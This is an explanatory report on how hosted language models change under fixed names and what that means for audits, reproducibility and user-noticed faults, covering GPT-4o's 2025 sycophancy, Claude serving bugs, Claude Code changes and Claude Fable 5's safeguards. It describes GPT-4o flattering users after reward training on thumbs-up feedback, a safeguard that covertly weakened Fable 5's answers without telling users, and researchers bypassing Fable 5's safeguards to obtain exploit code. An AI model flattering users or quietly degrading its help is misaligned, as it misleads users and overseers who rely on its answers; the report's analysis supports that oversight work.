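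A company that relied on one of these models would probably move to the same provider's newer model, and might assume the old audit still applied. Facchini tested that assumption by comparing each original model with a successor. Both OpenAI models ran on the same day in September 2026, but in the other pairs the original ran a year earlier. The gap in the table is the average difference in investment between founders from elite universities and founders from other universities, counting a refusal as zero.

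| Original → successor | Effect (d) | Gap in euros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 → DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 → Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

The two measures can change in opposite directions. Mistral's d more than doubled while the gap in euros shrank, because the newer model's amounts varied much less. All four successors differed significantly from their originals across the nine effects taken together. For elite education alone, only the DeepSeek change remained significant after correction across all the pairs.

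DeepSeek's newer model also favored elite founders more in who got funding, but less in how much funded founders received. With V3.1, elite founders were 7 percentage points more likely to get funding, and those who got it received about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With V4 Pro, these gaps were 33 points and about €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts that funded founders received would have reported a large improvement, although the gap in who got funding had grown almost fivefold. The share of elite founders who got funding rose from about 62% to about 91%, while the share for founders from the other universities stayed at a little over half.

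The size of the preference varied much more than its direction. All sixteen runs of the language-learning pitch favoured founders from elite universities. In the October round, six models also assessed pitches for businesses such as delivery-routing software and a physiotherapy app, and the preference was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for all three exceptions. For each of the other five models, the preference was between 1.6 and 2.7 times as large on one pitch as on another. These results are good evidence that current hosted models tend to favour founders from elite universities, but the figure of 0.47 describes only GPT-4.1's answers to one prompt on one day.

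A provider can put a different model behind the same name within weeks of release. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. According to Facchini, Google announced this in its changelog and kept the older name available because it redirects. Old software continued to work, which is convenient for most customers, but a researcher who sent the same requests before and after that date would have compared two models under one name.

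Facchini tested 3.7 Flash in September and deliberately requested 3.8 Flash by its own name in October. The elite-university effect rose from 0.41 to 0.61, and the advantage for female founders rose from 0.25 to 0.47. Facchini writes that the API response doesn't disclose the redirect, but the October calls didn't use the old name, so Facchini didn't test which served-model string a call to the old name returns.

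### Rerunning other researchers' studies

Most researchers who want to check a result start with somebody else's code, which may be incomplete or fail to run. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. Only five of the 18 ran. The team partly reproduced the results of two of those five and could not reproduce the other three.

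Angermeir and colleagues ran each study up to 30 times, or until it had cost $500, and checked whether the published figure fell within the range that contained 95% of their results. One study reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other programming languages. In 15 reruns, the range was 45.6% to 55.3%. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4, so they had to pick a snapshot, gpt-4-0613, without knowing whether it was the right one. The gap is far too large to be noise, but it could reflect a different version, a different software environment or an error in the original work.

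In some cases a successful rerun was not much more informative. One study had reported a precision of 75.2% for a method of finding security flaws in code. Angermeir and colleagues got values between 50% and 82% in 30 runs, so the published figure counted as reproduced, but so would a figure of 60%. Their clearest success was with a tool that extracts structure from software logs, where 25 of 32 published values fell within the range of the rerun results and the others were close.

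Hosting caused only part of the difficulty in repeating these studies. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to use. Eight identified their model only by a label such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Other attempts failed because of missing scripts or incompatible software libraries, which can prevent researchers from repeating a study of any kind of program. The only obstacle specific to commercial models was that the provider had withdrawn the model, which affected at least four of the 18 studies that had looked usable. Angermeir and colleagues had also hoped to check OpenAI's promise that its snapshots stay stable, but too few of the studies had specified a snapshot.

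Withdrawal is likely to affect a larger share of the biomedical literature. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific models from the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In about 42% of them, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it, since peer review can take up much of the time a model is available. The count excludes abstracts that name only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", because those names are too general to match to a retirement date.

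A model can become unavailable from a host even when its weights are public. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available to query, including Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google.

### Findings that newer models no longer show

A study can be accurate about an old model but a poor guide to current ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, examined how far this is true by retesting 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line and compared the expected effect in September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

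By this measure, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings were about failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking a fact in the middle of a long document. In 2023, for example, researchers found that 55% of the references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a reference. Findings about preferences and judgement lasted better. Models that grade other models' work still favour their own output, and more strongly than before.

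Among the results relevant to safety research, six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, while models' susceptibility to jailbreaks had weakened but not disappeared. A finding can count as expired even if some models still show a strong effect, because the verdicts are based on a trend across many models. The 44% expiry rate may also be higher than the rate for less famous findings, because developers have more reason to fix well-known failures.

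Queen and Zou measured how well findings carry over to new models. A person choosing a model today needs that information more than an exact rerun on GPT-3.5. The results don't imply that the original papers were wrong or that any provider secretly changed a model. They also can't help settle a dispute over whether a provider altered a particular model after its safety evaluation, which requires tests of that model.

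### Are closed models suitable for science?

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are "generally unsuitable" for evaluating models, comparing them or explaining their behaviour. One reason they give is the credit assignment problem. They also argue that a test of a model is useful only if its results apply to later runs of the same model, and that providers don't offer lasting access to fixed versions or proof that a version is fixed.

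They add that text output is often too little to measure what a researcher wants to know. In one of their examples, a camper forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater to use instead. To test whether a model has some grasp of the physical world, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to filling the sweater with "leaves", which would work, and "water", which wouldn't. The finished text shows only the word the model chose, not how it ranks "leaves" against "water". Asking the model directly which word makes more sense is a different test, because the result also depends on how well the model answers questions.

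*The Refutability Gap* makes a similar complaint about claims that language models can reason. A scientific claim has to be open to disproof, but continual model updates prevent other researchers from reproducing the results they want to challenge.

Michaelov and colleagues allow exceptions for existence proofs, for solutions that people can check themselves, and for using a closed model's score as a rough upper mark for judging open models. They also accept closed models in research on how AI systems affect people, because that research should study the systems people actually use. For most other work, they tell researchers to use an open-weight model if possible, and tell reviewers that a paper that ignores these problems deserves rejection.

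Researchers who find open-weight models too expensive to run themselves can use companies that host them cheaply, but this does not fully solve the versioning problem. Abraham and Bucknall showed that several inference hosts don't disclose the precision at which they run a model. Hosts can also drop a model, as Together AI did with DeepSeek-V3.1. The researcher needs the weights and a way to run them, and running the largest models is still expensive.

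The best reply to the general argument is that many important questions are about particular hosted systems. A regulator who wants to know how often GPT-6 Astra gives dangerous advice can't find out by testing a different model with public weights. The exception for harmful behaviour covers only part of this need, because Michaelov and colleagues treat such studies chiefly as proof that a behaviour can occur, and a regulator also has to know how common it is.

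Scientists can also study things that change. Nobody can repeat an opinion poll from September 2025, but the poll is still evidence if the pollsters reported the date, the questions and the margin of error, and a series of polls can show a trend. Similarly, Facchini's conclusion about elite universities doesn't depend on any one version staying fixed, because the preference appeared in models from five developers and at every date tested. Facchini therefore recommends that regulators audit whole classes of models as well as require providers to identify the version behind each answer.

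This reply is convincing for broad patterns and for dated measurements of a deployed product. It is weaker for small differences between models. If two hosted systems score 81% and 83%, a later change in either could reverse the order, and nobody could retest the original versions. The reply doesn't help studies that try to explain why a model behaves as it does, because researchers need access to the model's internal workings for that.

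### What a researcher has to record

In Facchini's first round, in September 2025, the software didn't save the served-model string, which is the model name the API returns. When GPT-4.1's results had changed a year later, there was no direct record of which version had produced the first ones. For the Google, Mistral and DeepSeek models, billing records gave some evidence of which models had been used, because the providers had charged for nearly the same number of input tokens as the study's own files contained. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, so the only evidence that the first GPT-4.1 answers came from gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 is that the study's program requested that version.

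Saving the model name returned in the response would have taken a line of code. It would have shown whether that name matched the one in the request, but it could not have proved that OpenAI was running the same weights.

The prompts were better documented, because the software saved each one to a file as it was sent. The project's files also contained a second version of the prompt, which limited investments to between €10,000 and €1,000,000, so without the saved prompts a critic could have suggested that the two rounds had used different versions.

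Raw answers are worth keeping too. In Facchini's experiment, 251 answers didn't follow the required format, and a simple program would have discarded them. In Claude's October answers, format errors were nearly three times as common for founders with minority names as for the others, so discarding the malformed answers would have slightly biased the study's main comparison. Because the full text was available, a fixed rule could recover the decision from every answer.

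For each call to a hosted model, a researcher should save:

- the requested model name, the served-model string and, where the provider still returns one, the backend fingerprint
- the date and time, and the route, such as the developer's own API or a gateway
- the exact text sent, including any system prompt
- all settings, including defaults, and any notice that the API rejected one
- the complete response, along with errors and retries

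Some of this has to appear in the published paper. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the full version string and propose a separate field for the query date. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, by 22 researchers, also ask for interaction logs and an open model as a baseline. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* advises recording the source of each result in a table and dating every leaderboard.

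The order of the calls also matters, because a model may change during a run. Facchini sent the six start-up pitches to every model in the same sequence, so such a change might explain a difference between two pitches. Random order would have separated the effect of the pitch from that of a model change. Facchini recommends it for future studies, along with switching back and forth between models. A researcher can also run an open-weight model from a saved copy in every round. If its results stay the same while the hosted model's results change, the researcher's prompts and code are unlikely to be the cause.

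## Quality faults in ChatGPT and Claude that users noticed first

People who use a model every day may notice a change within hours, while repeating an old study can reveal it months later. Three times in 2025 and 2026, users of ChatGPT and Claude complained about faults that the developers' own tests had missed. Each time, the developer later published a postmortem, an engineering account of the fault, so readers can compare the complaints with the causes. Outsiders cannot check most of the figures in these postmortems because only the companies have the server records.

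### The version of GPT-4o that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't draw attention to the update and gave little detail in its release notes.

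In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one person complained that it was calling people brilliant or even divine, and asked when users would get an explanation of how the model changed from day to day.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. A researcher who collected ChatGPT answers throughout that week would have sampled three systems: the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt.

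The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

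Before releasing the new version, OpenAI had run automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. Staff also tried the model by hand, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The automated results were good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

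User feedback helped cause GPT-4o's sycophancy as well as expose it. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them and may object only later, when they see that the model agrees with everything. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

Anyone could demonstrate ChatGPT's flattery by sharing a conversation, but only OpenAI could connect it to the reward signals or reveal its own testers' earlier doubts.

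### Three bugs in the servers behind Claude

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. By late August, developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the reports to three bugs in its serving stack.

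The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version of the model, which could read up to a million tokens at once. From 5 August, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, which got worse answers. Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context configuration handled ordinary requests badly. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

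About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is much higher than the share of requests misrouted because each person sends many requests. At a constant misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. The actual requests weren't independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky" and a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than average.

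The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that served its own API. A feature meant to speed up the software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

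The third bug affected sampling. Before drawing a token, Anthropic's software discards all but the most likely ones, usually keeping enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. Each model runs on dozens of chips or more, so the software has to compare probabilities from different chips to find the most likely tokens. To save time, Anthropic used approximate top-k, a fast method for finding the *k* most likely tokens that can make mistakes among the least likely of them. On TPUs, a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) sometimes made this operation return completely wrong results, so the software could discard the most likely token.

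Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 90% and the next most likely has 4%. If the software drops the first, the remaining probabilities are rescaled to total 100%, and the second token's chance rises to 40%. The bug could therefore remove a token that was far more likely than any other, whereas ordinary rounding matters only when two tokens are nearly tied.

An earlier workaround had hidden the problem, a bug in approximate top-k. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Some steps used 16-bit arithmetic and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper top-k bug. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and even switching on debugging tools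 could change its behaviour, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic confirmed the third bug in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. User reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, so Anthropic undid the change in that model on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too. It then switched to an exact top-k operation, which is slightly less efficient.

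The damage depended heavily on where a customer bought access to Claude.

| Bug | Anthropic's own API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak | Under 0.0004% of requests |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, rate not published | None | None |
| Faulty top-k | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, rate not published | None | None |

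On Vertex AI, fewer than one request in 250,000 went to the wrong server. A tester there would almost certainly have found nothing wrong with Claude, while someone using the same model through Anthropic's API could have collected bad answers. The misrouted requests presumably still reached Sonnet 4, so the served-model string would not have revealed the fault.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

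Anthropic checked changes to its servers with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also tried the model themselves and released each change to a small group first. These checks missed the faults users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. For instance, a coding agent that writes a syntax error may see the error message, correct the code and still pass the test.

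The low rates also made the first bug hard to measure. At a rate of 0.8%, the bug would misroute about eight questions in a 1,000-question benchmark. Even if this turned all eight answers from right to wrong, the model's score would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. Arnob estimates that even ten repeats of a 500-problem test would not reliably detect so small a fall. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

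Anthropic's privacy and security rules also restrict when and how staff can look at what people write to Claude, especially if the user hasn't submitted the conversation as feedback. The rules protect users, but they kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. Users who reported bad answers gave Anthropic evidence that its staff often couldn't look up themselves.

Even with many reports, the pattern was confusing because the three bugs overlapped in time and caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change to its routing.

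Anthropic's public account also changed during the investigation. It first reported a fault that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, as the developer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic status* (2025). On 9 September, it added two bugs in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 to the incident log *Model output quality* (2025) and thanked users for detailed reports that helped isolate them. It was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. A researcher who used the log on 10 September to decide which results to discard would have kept the affected Opus 3 data.

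The strength of the outside evidence depended on the symptom. A Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer was good evidence of a fault even if only one person saw it, because a working model almost never produces one. A complaint that Claude had become careless was much weaker evidence, since any model gives some careless answers. Neither kind of report could show how common the problem was or which component had failed.

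Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The three bugs explain the complaints without deliberate throttling, but outsiders cannot verify the denial. The denial covers capacity, not safety limits such as those Anthropic built into Claude Fable 5.

After the incident, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a comment by the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. Such a test could compare approximate top-k with the exact answer, so engineers wouldn't have to wait for an error to lower a benchmark score.

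### Claude Code got worse while the API stayed the same

In March 2026, users began complaining about Claude Code. The program runs on the user's computer, builds each request from a system prompt, the conversation so far and various settings, and sends it to Anthropic's servers. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic blamed three changes to how the program built these requests. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

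| Change | In effect (2026) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6's thinking at high effort occasionally took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster for most tasks and only slightly less capable. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog in Claude Code, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic restored the higher default when users said they would rather have better answers.

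The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of a conversation, called a cache, so that they don't have to process the whole text again for each request. The cache expires after an hour without activity, so the next request costs more. Claude Code was supposed to shorten that request by deleting the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, leaving Claude with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

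Code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product did not catch this bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff tried to reproduce it. Staff took more than a week to find the cause.

The third change told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested this for several weeks and saw no decline. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

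A test through the API would have missed all of this. Someone who ran Opus 4.6 through the API on 1 April, at high effort and with the full conversation history, would have measured a better system than the one most Claude Code users had. Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as the length limits in the prompt, so a reviewer who tried it only in Claude Code during its first four days could have blamed the model for the effects of those limits. Researchers who used the Agent SDK could have made the same mistake while believing they were testing the model directly.

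InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one user objected to Anthropic publishing benchmark results obtained with an older system prompt and then changing the prompt without telling anyone. It also reports that others pointed out that Claude Code sends some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model, which users can see only if they turn on detailed logging. An API score for Opus therefore doesn't fully describe a coding session that the user believes is running on Opus.

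### An audit of one user's logs

Because Claude Code keeps records on the user's computer, outsiders had more evidence than in 2025. The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, who filed it on 2 April, according to VentureBeat. The analysis, which benvanik (2026) also posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Claude wrote the analysis from the user's logs.

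In the logs, the agent read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%. The analysis attributed these changes to shorter reasoning. By mid-March, however, the logs no longer contained the reasoning text, so its length had to be estimated from an encrypted signature stored with each block, which had closely tracked the length while both were available. By this estimate, the typical block was already two-thirds shorter in late February.

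Boris Cherny (bcherny), who leads Claude Code, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display and had probably distorted the analysis. But he also confirmed that since 9 February Opus 4.6 had set the length of its own reasoning by default. The postmortem doesn't list that change among the causes.

The dates don't fit Anthropic's three causes well, although InfoQ judged that the symptoms matched them closely. The number of files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes. The period that the analysis calls "degraded" ended on 23 March, three days before the caching bug began. Of the three, only the lower effort setting could have contributed to the figures for that period.

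The user's work had changed too. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. The ratio of files read to edits was also unstable from the start, falling from 21.8 in the first few days of data to 6.3 in the following week. That drop is as steep as the one the analysis attributes to Anthropic. The logs are good evidence that the agent behaved differently in these projects, but they can't show how much of the difference came from Anthropic and how much from the user's work.

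### How much a complaint proves

Before Anthropic published the postmortem on 23 April, its employees had publicly rejected claims that the company was secretly weakening Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit". Claude Code had got worse, as they said, but many of them were wrong about the reason if Anthropic's account is correct.

Users also complain when a model hasn't changed. Suppose one answer in ten is poor by chance and a user asks 20 questions a day. That user will get five or more poor answers on about 4% of days. Among a million such users, about 43,000 would get that many poor answers on any given day, and some of them would post about it. Users' expectations also change. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raises the possibility that people get used to a model that once seemed magical and start to notice its flaws.

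The company BridgeMind's claim that Anthropic had weakened Opus 4.6 was partly true, but its test scores were poor evidence for it. On 12 April, BridgeMind announced that the model's accuracy on its hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof. VentureBeat reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft found that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks both runs shared, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. By the date of the announcement, Anthropic had already reversed two of its three changes to Claude Code and had not yet made the third.

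A provider's investigation can also miss a real fault. In August 2024, users complained about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic replied that it had changed neither the model nor the way it ran (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). The complaints may well have been a false alarm, but Anthropic based its reply on an initial investigation, and in both later incidents its first checks missed real faults.

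OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex. In October, Tibo and the Codex team (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they had found several smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time behind users' complaints, but no single large fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, published in January 2026, the user johnzfitch traced a problem with how Codex ran other programs to a security measure that OpenAI had first shipped on 1 October, a month before its report.

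Reports like this one, and results from outsiders who send a model the same prompts every day, are far more useful than general complaints. Anthropic, too, credited its 2026 repairs to people who had used the feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. The Codex user went further and supplied the cause, a way to reproduce the fault and measurements of its effect, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The user could diagnose the fault because the code ran on users' own computers and OpenAI publishes it on GitHub. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done the same for the top-k bug, which existed only on its servers.

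## Claude Fable 5 and its hidden safeguards

Providers sometimes weaken a model's answers on purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that made the model less useful for certain kinds of AI research without notice to the user. Anthropic replaced it with a visible safeguard within days. Over the next two months, it changed Fable 5's other safeguards twice under the same model name, and some test scores fell sharply.

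### One model under two names

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, would answer flagged requests and that users would see a notice each time.

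To release the model sooner, Anthropic set these classifiers to catch many harmless requests as well. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, and that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. But an average over all users is a poor guide to results on a particular test. ProgramBench, for example, asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, a kind of task the cybersecurity classifiers block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the two models' abilities and risks, therefore gives no separate Fable 5 score for that test.

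Anthropic also handled flagged requests differently in its apps and its API. In the apps, Opus 4.8 answered them automatically, but API customers got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. Two testers could therefore send Fable 5 the same flagged question, and one would get an answer from Opus 4.8 while the other got a refusal.

### A safeguard without a notice

The launch announcement did not mention a further restriction, on work that helps build frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed it in a passage of the 319-page system card. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* before Anthropic replaced the wording. The examples of restricted work were pretraining pipelines, systems for training a model across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic wrote that users would not be able to see this safeguard and that Fable 5 would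 "not fall back to a different model".

Instead, the safeguard would make Fable 5's own answers less effective. The passage listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model reads. A steering vector is a set of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, and leaves the rest unchanged. Anthropic did not say which methods it had used or how much worse they made the answers, but it reported that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures.

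Press accounts disagreed about what the safeguard did. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable 5's own answers. The original system card supports Goldman's account, and the revised card describes the first version of the safeguard as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Anthropic introduced rerouting later, when it replaced the hidden safeguard.

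An outsider may be able to detect a rerouted request from the served-model string, but that string would presumably not have revealed a weakened answer, because it would still have correctly named claude-fable-5.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Someone who sent 10,000 ordinary requests could expect it to affect about three, too few to notice. But if the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for nearly all the affected requests, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would lower that share.

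The safeguard could also have misled safety evaluators. To measure how much a model can speed up AI development, they ask the questions most likely to trigger such a filter. An outsider who tested Fable 5 in its first days might have concluded that it was poor at this work. Anthropic based its own assessment of AI research ability on Mythos 5.

### Why Anthropic hid it and why researchers objected

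Anthropic feared that its model would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious the risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A technical safeguard would also restrain those willing to break the terms.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an apology in which the company explained why it had kept the safeguards secret. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the developer needs time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard doesn't show them whether a rewording worked, so Anthropic could aim it at a narrower set of requests, release the model quickly and expect very few false positives.

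This is a reasonable argument for keeping a filter's exact triggers secret. But Anthropic also hid from users that the filter had been triggered. Someone doing harmless work who got a weakened answer had no reason to report a mistake or try another model, so Anthropic would have received fewer reports of false positives.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, objected in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying the user is "categorically misaligned AI". Lambert accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, and asked why AI research couldn't have a visible filter too. Because it didn't have one, Lambert could no longer trust Fable 5 for work on building models.

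Others objected to the restriction itself. In a post that Goldman quotes, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, warned that the limits would also hurt medical research that depends on AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would strengthen the claim that companies use AI safety to justify monopoly.

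In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered it legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable 5, even if part of the motive was commercial, but called the secrecy a serious mistake. The secrecy was the larger problem for outside evaluation because once users know that a provider may secretly weaken answers on a subject, they can't tell whether a bad answer on that subject is an unintentional error.

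Anthropic quickly gave way, telling Fortune on 10 June that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", it said. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in biology and cybersecurity, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

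On 11 June, Anthropic also rewrote the system card. The company noted in the changelog that it had replaced the safeguard, but the safeguards section now describes only the visible version. Anyone who cites the card for Fable 5's safeguards therefore has to say which revision they read.

### Suspension, return and a new classifier

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

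The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

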